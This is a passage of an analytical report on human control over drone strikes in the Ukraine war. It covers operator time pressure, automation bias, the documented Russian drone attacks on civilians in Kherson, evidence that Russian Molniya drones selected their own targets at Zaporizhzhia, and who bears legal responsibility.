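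Hardly any weapon would meet that standard if "full" meant complete knowledge. Crews in Ukraine could widen their view, for example by watching from a second drone or, as at Borysivka, comparing the video with a digital map. These methods help locate a building or vehicle but may not reveal who is inside. If soldiers and residents drive identical vans, a better camera will not help the operator identify which van is a lawful target. Human Rights Watch's *Hunted From Above* (2025), a study of Russian drone attacks in Kherson, urges Ukrainian forces to make any civilian vehicles they use for military purposes distinguishable from other civilian vehicles.

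### Time to decide

The time available for a decision ranged from ten minutes or more for a Lancet pilot to 30 seconds or less in some Ukrainian units. Endurance is also limited, so near the end of a flight, the crew of a munition that cannot be recovered must hit something or waste it. This gives them a reason to accept a doubtful target. How often crews did so for this reason is unknown.

Blanchard and Bruun warn that when software speeds up targeting, forces can carry out more attacks before better information arrives, including reports that civilians are present. Their warning is about decision-support software, but the same reasoning applies to a pilot who receives coordinates from such software and has only a short flight to check them.

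Operators who have more time do not necessarily use it to check their targets. According to the Monitoring Mission, Russian operators in Kherson scanned large areas before homing in on cars clearly visible on screen. In some cases they seem to have attacked the first moving vehicle they saw.

### Too much work and too little

An FPV pilot has to fly the aircraft, interpret the video and judge the target at the same time, so automating some of the flying may help. Puscas cites studies of reconnaissance drones whose operators wanted to "fly the camera", pointing it where they needed to look without managing the aircraft. Designers responded with controls that removed the need to steer roll, pitch and yaw directly. FPV pilots divide their attention in a similar way, although the reconnaissance drones were not diving at targets.

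People supervising a machine cannot stay alert for long while waiting for something rare to happen, and when it happens they need time to work out what is going on. A British defence ministry study that Puscas cites recommends giving supervisors defined objects to search for and anomalies to explore. This research applies more to an operator watching a Harop circle for hours than to an FPV pilot on a flight of a few minutes.

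*Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article about Ukraine in The Cipher Brief, illustrates the workload higher up the chain. Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in video from drones and other cameras, or about one every 50 seconds around the clock, and people then check the results. The article asks when such checking becomes a fiction. That depends on how many people check the results and how many of the results lead to strikes, which the weekly total doesn't show. One person could not check 12,000 items a week, but 100 analysts working 40 hours each would have 20 minutes for each item.

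The article also reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a single week, and that front-line units were at 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength. These losses probably left the surviving pilots with more missions and less rest. Software that lets fewer people control more drones would ease the shortage but leave each person less time per target.

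### Training

Operators need to know how to fly, when the software is likely to fail, and whom they may lawfully attack. The best public evidence is about flying, which many students on Ukraine's FPV course failed to master. Soldiers can learn to use the newer automatic functions within a day, but that doesn't show how well they understand the ways those functions fail.

Puscas argues that operators need a good mental model of a system before they use it, so that they trust it about as much as it deserves. Operators who trust it too much accept its errors, and those who trust it too little reject good advice or switch off useful functions. Software updates make this harder, because experience with an earlier version may be a poor guide to the new one. Long use of reliable automation can also weaken the manual skills an operator needs when it fails.

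Much less is known about training in the law. Bode and Watts ask states to publish the level and type of training that operators of loitering munitions receive. Human Rights Watch urges Russia to train all its drone operators in the laws of war and to make sure they know the penalties for breaking them. The operators who hit buses through their roof vents showed that flying skill does not replace training in the law.

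### Stopping an attack

The law requires an operator to cancel an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. To do so, the operator has to notice the problem, decide in time and still be able to redirect the weapon. A quadcopter pilot can stop the attack until the drone releases its grenade. An FPV pilot can steer away until the last moments of the dive, provided there is somewhere safe for an armed drone to come down. Once the drone has locked onto a target, the pilot can usually abort only while the radio link works.

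According to Puscas, an operator must be able to observe what a machine is doing, predict what it will do and direct it to do something else. Jamming can stop the operator from observing and directing the machine at the same time. After that, the pilot has control only to the extent that they correctly predicted, before locking on, what the machine would do.

Most of the models in Watts and Bode's catalogue reportedly have an abort function, but there is much less evidence of how often crews used it. Strike videos are a poor source for this because units have little reason to post footage of attacks they called off. Such cases are probably missing from the public record, as are many failures.

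### Automation bias

Automation bias, or trusting a machine's suggestion too readily, can lead people to stop checking whether the suggestion is wrong. In a talk summarised in Digital Watch's *Meaningful human control of weapons systems*, Sharkey argued that a person who has to approve a target chosen by a program does not look for contradictory information, and that a person with only a short time to veto an attack tends to accept the evidence already on the screen.

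Sharkey prefers that a person deliberate about a target before starting any attack. He ranks choosing from a program's list of targets second, followed by approving a single suggestion, having limited time to veto it, and having no part in the decision. The order is plausible, since each step leaves the person less reason or opportunity to form an independent view. But a hurried pilot flying entirely by hand may think less about a target than an analyst who has 20 minutes to check a suggestion.

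Automation bias is hard to detect from outside because operators who miss very different numbers of errors can have similar approval rates. Suppose that software proposes 200 targets, of which ten are wrong, and that operators never reject a correct one. An operator who catches eight of the errors approves 192 targets and wrongly attacks two. One who catches only two approves 198 and wrongly attacks eight. Their approval rates are 96 and 99 per cent, but the second operator makes four times as many wrongful attacks. The Cipher Brief recommends treating approval rates near 100 per cent under heavy load as a warning, and auditing how often people overrule the software. An army could learn more by occasionally inserting known errors during training and counting how many its operators catch.

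The best-known accidents come from air defence. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, for a fighter and shot it down. Puscas attributes the mistake partly to a confusing display, which made the airliner seem to be descending towards the ship, and partly to too much trust in the ship's Aegis combat system. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, also discusses the loss of two other airliners, in 2014 and 2020, and two cases from the 2003 invasion of Iraq in which air defences hit friendly forces. She argues that the difficulties of working with complex automated systems contributed to these failures.

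Air-defence crews often have only seconds to decide, and they judge distant aircraft largely from processed sensor data. An FPV pilot usually watches live video of the target and has no machine suggestion to trust. Automation bias is therefore a weak explanation for mistakes in manual flying. It is more relevant to drones such as the Bumblebee, whose software points out possible targets, but research on other systems can only show that the danger is real. Measuring it would require tests with drone crews.

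Blanchard and Bruun describe how a tool that is meant to advise people can become an autonomous weapon in practice. If a crew passively approves whatever the software recommends, a person remains in the procedure but exercises only nominal oversight. How likely this is depends on three things outside the recognition software itself:

- **The setting.** Mistakes are less likely to kill civilians in a place with few civilians, and software is harder to rely on in cluttered surroundings that change quickly.
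- **The connections.** A program that sends its results straight to a weapon leaves fewer occasions for someone to question them than a program on a separate screen.
- **The rules of approval.** Procedures determine who may authorise a strike, what that person must check, and how much pressure there is to move quickly.

A munition that suggests targets also carries the warhead that would strike them, which makes the rules for approving a strike especially important. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) warns that over-reliance on computational models could displace the judgement of context needed to weigh civilian harm when assessing proportionality. A confidence score of 90 per cent for "truck" does not indicate whether destroying the truck is worth the danger to people beside it.

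### Whether accepted use lowers the standard

Bode and Watts's argument that armed forces are accepting a lower standard of control, which Bode restated and broadened in 2025, has five steps:

1. States broadly agree that people should control the use of force, but have not agreed how much control is enough.
2. When the standard is unclear, the way armies design and use weapons gradually fills the gap. Bode calls the result a social norm, an understanding of appropriate behaviour that is often unwritten.
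3. Loitering munitions weaken control over particular strikes. The exact target may be unknown at launch, an operator may know too little to doubt the software, and the weapon may have a latent ability to attack without approval.
4. Armies have accepted the weapons on these terms. At least 16 states have acquired models in the catalogue, without openly examining what this means for human control.
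5. A lower standard is therefore becoming normal, although no government deliberately chose it.

Governments use phrases such as "human oversight" without specifying how long a person must look at a target. Practice plausibly fills that gap, but it could set a demanding standard as well as a weak one. Bode and Watts acknowledged in June 2023 that most makers describe an operator who must authorise force, and that loitering munitions did not then appear to be in use as autonomous weapons. They recommended that states retain "the current standard of real-time, direct human assessment". If that was still the standard, accepted practice had not yet lowered it.

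They could reply that the formal standard has survived while its quality has declined. The argument then depends mostly on the claim that loitering munitions weaken control, and the evidence for that is mixed. Bode points to the endurance of models designed to attack people and to their ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres, and concludes that an attack might happen anywhere within a large area. But these are maximum figures, and Lancet crews usually flew to a target that scouts had already found, so it was much less uncertain where the munition would strike. The concern is stronger for munitions sent out to search for a target.

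Whether operators gained or lost control also depends on which weapon was replaced. A gun crew firing at map coordinates often never sees the target, whereas an FPV pilot watches it until close to impact, so replacing shells with drones probably gave operators control over the individual strike. They may lose that control when a munition that suggests its own targets replaces a piloted drone, and both changes can happen in the same army.

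Critics of the argument can also point out that silently using a weapon is not enough to create a new rule of customary international law, which requires general practice that states accept as law. This is a good answer to the claim that the spread of loitering munitions has made weak control lawful. It is less effective against Bode, who is mainly concerned with social norms, which she distinguishes from legal ones. She also argues that military practice can influence how states interpret existing duties such as proportionality, which could happen without any new rule.

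Many loitering munitions let operators call off an attack after launch, which an artillery crew cannot do after firing. This is an advantage when the link works and the operator is paying attention. iPRAW, a research panel on regulating autonomous weapons, has argued that new techniques often improve human control by providing more frequent updates and allowing timelier intervention. It also said that cooperation between people and machines may make weapons more precise.

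Better guidance may also reduce stray hits, because fewer drones would crash in random places after losing their link. But precision protects bystanders only if the operator is aiming at a lawful target, and the Monitoring Mission found that advances in targeting had made drones more precise without increasing the protection of civilians.

The argument is better at explaining how a standard might fall unnoticed than at proving that it already has. The replies do not settle the matter either, because operators could still approve strikes carelessly with a drone that is more accurate or is advertised as having an abort function.

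### The attacks on civilians in Kherson

Ukrainian forces retook the city of Kherson in November 2022, and Russian forces withdrew across the Dnipro River. From mid-2024, Russian drone operators on the opposite bank repeatedly attacked people in the city and nearby settlements. The UN Human Rights Council's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine investigated the attacks. *They are hunting us* (2025), its report, concludes that Russian forces deliberately attacked civilians, and that the killings amounted to murder as a crime against humanity.

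Three investigations used overlapping but separate evidence:

| Investigation | Area | Main evidence | Drone videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring Mission | Front-line areas across Ukraine | 3,030 verified civilian casualties, site visits and interviews | More than 100 from Kherson region |
| Commission of Inquiry | Kherson city and 16 other localities | 91 interviews and more than 600 Telegram posts | More than 300, of which it geolocated 124 |
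| Human Rights Watch | Antonivka and the Dniprovskyi district of Kherson | 59 interviews, 36 of them with survivors and witnesses | 83 from Telegram channels |

Most of the drones in Kherson were not loitering munitions. According to the Commission of Inquiry, operators mainly used commercial drones that dropped explosives and flew back, and only occasionally drones that blew up on impact. All the attacks that Human Rights Watch describes in detail involved quadcopters. The Monitoring Mission attributes most civilian drone casualties across the front-line areas to FPV drones, but it covered a much larger area and may have used the term more broadly. Whether the drone dropped explosives or blew up on impact, a pilot chose the target by live video, which is the important similarity for human control.

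On 28 September 2024 a drone followed Anastasia Pavlenko, a 23-year-old mother of two, for nearly 300 metres as she cycled through the city. Video from the drone shows her swerving for at least 13 seconds before the operator dropped a munition beside her. She survived with injuries to her neck, leg and rib. Human Rights Watch documented at least 45 strikes that appeared to deliberately target civilians or civilian objects. In eight cases, it matched witnesses' accounts with videos posted on channels affiliated with the Russian military.

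In October 2024 a 68-year-old man near Antonivka got out of his car when he noticed a drone following it. He told the Monitoring Mission that he pulled at his grey hair to show his age and raised his hands to show he was unarmed. The operator then dropped a munition on him. The mission also recorded at least 29 attacks on ambulances and emergency workers. By the end of April 2025 it had counted 179 civilians killed and 1,481 injured by short-range drones in Kherson region.

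Some operators may have mistaken civilians for soldiers. A local official told the mission that a drone had killed a nurse's 71-year-old husband in the street, and that a Telegram post had then described him as a Ukrainian soldier. The operator may have believed he was one, or whoever wrote the post may have lied. The mission, which is more cautious about intent than the Commission of Inquiry, found that operators had violated the duties of distinction and precaution, and that some incidents might amount to deliberate attacks on civilians.

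The Telegram posts make it hard to explain all the attacks as mistakes. Channels linked to the Russian units involved published maps of a "red zone" and announced that drone teams would destroy any transport inside it. Human Rights Watch points out that such posts are not lawful warnings, because civilians who stay remain protected. The Commission of Inquiry found that most attacks took place in daylight and that the people in the videos it documented were visibly civilian. It concluded that the attacks followed an organisational policy and were meant primarily to spread terror.

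The United Nations' *UN Commission says Russian drones target civilians and destroy infrastructure* (2025) reported in September that the attacks extended over more than 300 kilometres along the river, a wider area than in earlier findings. In May the commissioners had said the conduct might also amount to forcible transfer of the population. By October they had concluded that it did, according to UN News' *Russian army committing murder in Ukraine* (2025). Euromaidan Press (2025) notes that the October report applied a standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than the standard a criminal court requires for a conviction.

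Investigators had much less access to evidence about Ukrainian attacks. Russia accused Ukrainian forces of attacking civilians with drones in occupied parts of Kherson region, but the Commission could not corroborate this because Russia did not cooperate. The Monitoring Mission had no public Ukrainian footage to review. It attributed 89 per cent of civilian drone casualties to Russian attacks in territory held by Ukraine. The strong evidence of Russian crimes in Kherson does not show that Ukrainian operators always followed the law.

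In many of these attacks, operators attacked civilians even though they had what supporters of human control usually ask for: a clear picture, enough time to follow the target, a working link and considerable skill. An order to destroy any vehicle in a mapped area also leaves an operator little to judge. An operator who obeys it applies a target profile as crude as any a machine uses, although a person can recognise an ambulance and refuse to attack it.

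### Responsibility when a person approves

Bode asks governments to specify the purpose of human control, which could include correcting the machine's mistakes, stopping it in an emergency, slowing decisions, protecting human dignity and ensuring that somebody is accountable. In Kherson the operators did not protect civilians, but prosecutors can still ask who flew the drone, what that person saw and who gave the orders. Commanders can be criminally responsible for ordering attacks on civilians, or for failing to prevent or punish them, and the state is responsible for what its armed forces do.

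Video can help prove intent. Footage of a drone following a cyclist for thirteen seconds is evidence that the operator saw her and had time to stop the attack. Human Rights Watch recommends that armed forces keep flight logs and let investigators examine them. The logs would help connect a video with a particular drone and unit. When it announced its findings, Human Rights Watch (2025) described the attacks as apparently "deliberate or reckless" and as war crimes either way. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for the crime of attacking civilians, so evidence of what the operator knew could decide a case.

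Responsibility becomes less clear when a person approves a machine's mistaken suggestion. If the operator honestly believed that a civilian van was a military truck, it may be impossible to prove a deliberate attack on civilians. Blanchard and Bruun stress that legal responsibility cannot pass to the machine, but they find it hard to assign among people because designers, developers, commanders and operators may all have contributed to the error, and the software may be too opaque for investigators to reconstruct why it made the suggestion. The operator also risks being blamed for everything, because the approval is the easiest act to identify, even though an operator who had ten seconds and a poor picture had less real control than the commander who set up the procedure.

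A person's approval gives investigators a starting point, but it does not guarantee an investigation. When Human Rights Watch published its report in June 2025, it knew of no credible Russian effort to investigate or stop the attacks in Kherson.

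## Drones that choose their own targets in Ukraine, 2024 to 2026

In Kherson, Russian pilots could see the people they attacked. Ukrainian sources have also described attacks since 2024, by both Ukrainian and Russian drones, in which nobody approved the particular target. The strength of the evidence varies widely. One report relies only on a drone maker's account, while another is based on several wrecks and a computer whose memory investigators say they could read.

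### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

In June 2026 *New Scientist* reported a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company. He said that in a test in about mid-2024, a crew sent ten quadcopters towards Russian positions near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. According to Craig S. Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, the drones then switched to a mode in which onboard software searched a defined area and attacked what it found. The crew received no video. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying that "everything it sees will be killed". Pilots later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

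If this account is accurate, the ten drones were autonomous weapons under both the American and ICRC definitions, because software chose each target within an area that people had selected. The source says his own side used the drones, whereas the UN Panel was describing other people's use of the Kargu-2 in Libya.

Little else supports the claim. Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, writes in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably never will. In August 2026, UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* called Kokhanovskyy's statements the only evidence that soldiers had died this way. The drones sent no video of the strike, but a test should leave other records, such as launch orders, software settings and footage from the pilots who inspected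 the result.

Even that footage, filmed afterwards, could show bodies and a wrecked truck but not which weapon hit them, and Chasiv Yar was a heavily contested town. Pictures from just before the test would help. The reported result also falls well short of the boast. If a separate drone hit each soldier and the truck, seven of the ten drones remain unaccounted for. They may have crashed, found nothing, or struck something that the pilots did not notice.

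Kokhanovskyy sells drones, so he had a reason to make the test sound impressive. But he was describing conduct that Ukraine's rules now prohibit, which a supplier would be unlikely to invent at an event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy. His story is believable, though nobody outside the test has been able to check it. Wilkins nevertheless treated the interview as confirmation in *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers*, while Smith kept the words "if accurate".

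According to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the trial. One academic told *New Scientist* that the test must have shown the military value of keeping people involved. That is possible, but the company could also have stopped because of the ministry's rules or the risk to Ukrainian troops. A drone that attacks everything it sees endangers its own side and any medics, surrendering soldiers or remaining residents in the area.

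### The V2U and the tests in Crimea

In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russia's V2U, a small strike drone, could search for and select targets by itself. A Ukrainian military commentator quoted by UNITED24 Media described the drone more modestly, saying that its machine vision, which runs on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, was for "terminal targeting" and worked like a self-guiding warhead. The Jetson Orin is a small computer for robots that costs a few hundred dollars.

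Both descriptions could be true, depending on whether a person marks the target before the final approach. As with the Jetson TX2 in the Lancet, the computer alone is not enough to determine whether someone does.

Ukrainian officials have made similar claims about larger drones. In Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, Major General Vladyslav Klochkov says the MS001, a version of the Shahed, "sees, analyzes, decides, and strikes without external commands". However, a drone could see and analyze while flying to a place that a person had chosen.

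Ukraine has also been moving toward drones that choose their own targets. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026) reported that soldiers from the Khartia Brigade said in March 2026 that the Bumblebee drone's software could pick out a particular target from a database, and that the drone could work with or without a pilot. When Chivers wrote about the Bumblebee at the end of 2025, a person had to designate each target. The soldiers' description may mean that this has changed, or only that the drone can finish an attack after losing contact with its pilot.

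The clearest official statement comes from former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, who said that Ukraine's armed forces were testing AI systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select targets independently, according to the independent Russian news outlet Meduza (2026). Meduza adds that nobody has reported any deaths from "those attacks", a phrase that implies the drones struck real targets. Fedorov was in a position to know about the tests and had little reason to invent a claim so awkward for Ukraine's stated policy. His statement is therefore better evidence of Ukrainian testing than Kokhanovskyy's interview, but it does not specify which drones took part, what they may attack or how large an area they search.

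### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

The most detailed evidence concerns the Molniya, a small Russian fixed-wing drone. Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous AI drones against the city of Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Ukrainian units first shot down AI-equipped Molniyas in late June, according to sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026). The article reads much like publicity for the company that made the interceptors. It reports that Russia usually launched up to ten of the drones at a time and names the 50th Separate Unmanned Systems Brigade, "Varyag", as the likely operator.

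On 3 July, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who then advised the defence minister, wrote that Russia had begun using these drones on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia. The news site DSnews (2026) quotes his warning that drone detectors no longer helped. These detectors pick up radio signals between a drone and its pilot, so they cannot detect a drone that does not transmit.

Three days later, about six drones flew towards the city in a group. One headed for a petrol station but failed to get around a nearby building, hit a wall and exploded, scattering fragments. The Insider names the three people it killed as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old college student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. Bubynets died in hospital, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026).

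The New York Times reported the Ukrainian investigation on 24 August. Investigators think the attack worked as follows:

1. A crew programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station.
2. The drone compared the view from its camera with stored images of the terrain to stay on course.
3. Near the station, its software looked for kinds of object that it had learned to recognise, probably including propane tanks.
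4. The software chose one of these objects as the final target and steered towards it.

On this account, a person chose the petrol station and the drone's software selected what to hit there. As with the column of tanks, whether the drone counts as an autonomous weapon depends on the definition. Under the American definition, one could argue that the crew had already selected the station as the target and that the software only picked the point of impact. Under the ICRC's definition, the drone looks autonomous because a stored profile of a tank would have triggered the strike.

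The three victims died because a drone carrying explosives through a city could not steer around a building. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the software identified them as targets. Better steering might not have saved anyone, since a direct hit on propane tanks could have killed more people. According to the Ukrainian account, a person chose to target a petrol station in a city, and that was probably the most consequential decision.

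### What the wreckage can establish

Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators examined the remains of this drone and of others that had struck Zaporizhzhia. Each finding rules out some explanations but leaves others possible.

| Finding | What it counts against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A camera, but no antenna for contact with an operator | A pilot steering by radio | Flight to fixed coordinates, or target selection by software |
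| No radio signals from a group of about six drones | A pilot watching live video over a radio link | The same two possibilities |
| A Jetson Orin computer | A drone too simple to recognise objects | Recognition, tracking or visual navigation |
| Stored images of terrain | Reliance on satellite navigation alone | Who or what chose the final target |
| Readable code listing kinds of target | A drone that could only navigate | Recognition software that was on board but not in use |
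| Similar wrecks from before 6 July | A misreading of one damaged drone | An error that the same investigators made repeatedly |

The missing antenna is useful evidence because a drone without one, unlike the Kargu-2, cannot receive a pilot's commands by radio, and nobody can mark a target for it during the flight. A fibre-optic drone does not transmit by radio either, but investigators could hardly miss its spool of cable.

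The remaining alternative explanation is that the drone navigates by camera to coordinates and explodes there. This is a serious possibility because Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN list the Molniya among the drones that use the same visual navigation module as the Geran-4 and Geran-5. Such a drone would also carry a camera, a computer and terrain images, and would not need an antenna. But that module runs on a cheaper computer, and a Jetson Orin makes more sense if the drone also has to classify objects.

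The code is the strongest evidence that the drone chose its own target, because a drone that flies only to coordinates would not need a list of objects to attack. Ukrainian officials say the makers had not encrypted the computer, so experts could examine both the images and the software. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) also reports that the object-recognition code was readable.

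Ukraine handled all of this wreckage, and it benefits when other governments think Russia has gone too far or tighten controls on the computers, which reached Russia despite export restrictions. Ukrainian officials showed New York Times reporters two similar drones that had stayed largely intact. The reporters photographed a module in each, and Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins. The newspaper's article does not show the remains of the drone that killed the three civilians, and the only evidence of what that drone's memory contained is the investigators' account.

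The evidence still makes it likely that Russia sent drones to Zaporizhzhia that could choose their final targets, and fairly likely that the fatal drone was one of them. It is much stronger than the evidence from Libya or Chasiv Yar. Ukraine could strengthen it further by giving an independent laboratory a complete copy of the memory. The laboratory could run the software on pictures of propane tanks, cars and people and record which ones triggered a steering command. A flight log, if one survived, could show whether the software had picked an object before the drone hit the wall.

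### Competing claims to be first

News organisations have described both Chasiv Yar and Zaporizhzhia as the site of the first killing by an autonomous drone. CNN Brasil presented Zaporizhzhia as the first case in which AI-operated equipment had killed anyone, although Kokhanovskyy's claim had been public for two months. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) limited the claim to killings by Russia. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS was the most careful, calling Zaporizhzhia the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system had caused civilian deaths.

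Bondar's claim is compatible with Kokhanovskyy's, which concerns Russian soldiers, Ukrainian drones and an event two years earlier. Bondar's claim also covers only documented cases, so Zaporizhzhia may be the earliest with decent physical evidence even if earlier attacks killed people. Russia had reportedly been testing such drones there for weeks, and anyone who saw one explode would have had no reason to think it wasn't a piloted Molniya.

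For generations, landmines have killed people whom no one had selected, so neither attack was the first in which a weapon did so. An attack's novelty is also a poor measure of its harm. In Kherson, a drone campaign that relied on pilots killed at least 30 civilians and injured 483 between May and mid-December 2024, according to city council figures reported by Human Rights Watch.

The number of autonomous drones seems to be growing, and it matters more than which drone killed first. At a briefing on 29 October 2026, Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that dozens of "such" Molniyas were flying and attacking near Zaporizhzhia every day. According to the news site Glavcom (2026), he said a drone could follow a road, examine objects in its camera's view and attack something that matched its settings, such as a truck or a fuel tanker. He was also talking about visual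 navigation, so it is unclear how many of these Molniyas choose their own targets.

McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, thinks a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones is plausible within a few years, but stresses that such drones do not yet dominate the war.

### How a good detector produces bad targets

A drone that searches for targets along a road has a harder task than one that looks for propane tanks at a known address. It passes many more objects, most of them harmless, so its choice of targets can be unreliable even if its software performs well on each object.

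In a hypothetical example, a drone searches an area that contains five military trucks and 200 harmless objects that look somewhat like them. The software detects 80 per cent of the trucks and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the harmless objects, which gives four true candidates and four false ones. If the drone attacks a candidate at random, it has an even chance of hitting something harmless, even though the manufacturer could truthfully advertise a false-alarm rate of only 2 per cent.

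The share of candidates that are real is

0.8 × T / (0.8 × T + 0.02 × H),

where T is the number of real targets and H the number of harmless objects. The table shows what happens as the search area grows.

| Search area | Real targets | Harmless objects | True candidates | False candidates | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original area | 5 | 200 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Wider, no more targets | 5 | 1,000 | 4 | 20 | 17% |
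| Wider still, no more targets | 5 | 2,000 | 4 | 40 | 9% |
| Twice the original, twice the targets | 10 | 400 | 8 | 8 | 50% |

A wider search usually lowers the share of real targets among the objects a drone finds, because it adds harmless objects at a faster rate than real targets. Commanders send drones first to places where they expect to find the enemy, so extending the search tends to add more farms, car parks and ordinary traffic than military trucks.

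Developers can make the software stricter, but it will then miss more targets. If it detects only 60 per cent of the real trucks and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the harmless objects, it produces three true candidates and one false one in the original area, a large improvement. In the larger area, with 2,000 harmless objects, it produces three true candidates and ten false ones. To find four trucks there and have nine out of ten candidates be real, the software could wrongly flag only about one harmless object in 4,500.

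Civilian trucks pose a worse problem, because they may match the target profile perfectly. If five army trucks and 50 civilian trucks of the same model are on one road, software that detects 80 per cent of trucks will flag four army trucks and 40 civilian ones. It will have classified all 44 correctly as trucks. More training pictures of trucks would not help, because a truck's shape does not show whether it is carrying ammunition or food.

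A person watching the video would also struggle to tell two identical trucks apart, but might see soldiers climbing out of one, know that a bus company uses the road in the morning, or decide to leave a doubtful vehicle alone. Designers could give software some of this information and a rule to break off the attack when in doubt. The published descriptions of the Molniya do not mention such a rule.

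### When large numbers help

Molfar and AIN's claim that numbers cancel out a 25 per cent error rate depends on what the 25 per cent measures. It could have three quite different meanings:

- **The software misses a quarter of real targets.** Large numbers do help here. If three drones search independently, the chance that all of them miss a given truck is under 2 per cent. The real figure would be higher, because camouflage that hides a truck from one drone probably hides it from the others.
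- **A quarter of strikes hit the wrong object.** Large numbers do not help here, because 100 strikes produce 25 wrongful hits and 1,000 produce 250.
- **The software flags a quarter of harmless objects.** In the original example this gives 50 false candidates and at most five true ones. Most drones would attack the wrong thing.

Real targets also run out. Once the drones have destroyed all five trucks, any further strike can only hit wreckage or something harmless, but a drone that receives no reports from the others cannot detect that no real targets remain.

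These errors may cost the attacker little. If only 9 per cent of candidate targets are real trucks, the attacker needs about 11 strikes on average to hit one. At the price of Ukraine's Lupynis drone, 11 drones cost about $5,300, which is little compared with the value of a military truck and its cargo. Commanders therefore have only a weak financial reason to demand better software, even though strikes on false targets endanger people nearby.

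The claim is more convincing on an empty stretch of the front, where errors may do little more than waste drones, than on a road outside Zaporizhzhia, where they could kill civilians. Even on the empty stretch, wounded and surrendering soldiers would still be at risk.

### Ukraine's rule and its reasons for loosening it

UNITED24 Media, an outlet linked to the Ukrainian state, reports that defence ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stage. The same article says that Ukraine has no official policy or framework on deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. These statements can both be true if the ministry has a rule but no wider policy on testing, exceptions and permitted targets. Tom's Hardware describes the rule more narrowly, as a ban on fully autonomous targeting of people, which would leave more room for attacks on empty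 vehicles or radars.

The Crimea tests are hard to reconcile with the broad version of the rule. The ministry may exempt tests, may allow autonomous attacks on equipment, or may have tolerated a breach. Officials at the event where Kokhanovskyy spoke said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. If the Chasiv Yar test happened as Kokhanovskyy described, it went well beyond any exception for equipment, though it is unclear whether the current rule applied in mid-2024.

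Of the cases so far, this one comes closest to showing that a government is accepting a lower standard of control. Ukraine has a stated standard, reported tests appear to fall below it, and a former minister has acknowledged some of those tests. But these were tests rather than routine use, and Ukraine has kept that standard in place. The evidence would be stronger if the ministry formally allowed units to let drones choose human targets, or kept supplying such drones while knowing that units used them that way.

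Ukraine's case for more autonomy starts with the need to survive. The country faces jamming, a shortage of soldiers and now Russia's apparent use of autonomous drones. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". Maksym Savanevskyi, communications director of The Fourth Law, a company that sells drone guidance, told LB.ua that it was no longer possible to stop the technology's development.

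Hoskins's claim is probably right as a prediction, but that does not make every means lawful. The law of armed conflict already accounts for military necessity, and its limits apply even to a country fighting for its existence. Russia's violations do not release Ukraine from its duties towards civilians. Necessity is a good argument for sending an autonomous drone against air-defence radars in open country, but a poor one for using a drone that attacks everything it finds.

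Hoskins also calls the idea of a human in the loop "a nonsensical argument", because operators face pressure to defer to the machine. He argues that an operator who correctly disagrees with the software makes no difference overall. But if the software flags a civilian van and the operator refuses the strike, the people in the van live. Pressure to agree is a reason to give operators more time and to protect those who refuse. It supports removing operators only if they almost never catch an error.

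### Who is responsible when nobody approved the target

Small Wars Journal asked in June 2026 whether responsibility for the deaths near Chasiv Yar would fall on the programmer, the commander who launched the drones or the government that permitted the test. The answer depends on what each of them decided and knew. People still made decisions in every case described here, although nobody approved the final target.

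In Zaporizhzhia, somebody apparently chose a petrol station as a target and sent an explosive drone through the city to it. A court could examine that decision much as it would examine a Shahed strike. If the station was purely civilian, the attack was unlawful whichever object the software picked. If it supplied the army, the planners still had to weigh the likely harm to customers and passers-by, including the harm from a drone that crashed on the way. The software creates little gap in responsibility here, because the unlawful part of the attack probably came before the software did anything.

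Responsibility is harder to assign when a drone searches a road for targets. Suppose it mistakes a milk tanker for an army fuel tanker and kills the driver. The developers may have trained the software on too few civilian vehicles. The ministry may have approved it after tests on an empty range. The commander may have chosen a busy road, or trusted a low false-alarm rate without asking how many harmless vehicles used the road. Each contributed to the death, and perhaps none intended it or clearly foresaw it.

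Mako points out that commanders remain legally responsible for the systems they use, and an investigation should begin with the commander, who chose when and where to launch and could have chosen a smaller area or not launched at all. If the commander knew that about half the objects the drone might attack were harmless, the launch could amount to an indiscriminate attack, which the law prohibits even if the attacker does not want to hit civilians. If the developers had hidden the error rate, they would bear more of the blame.

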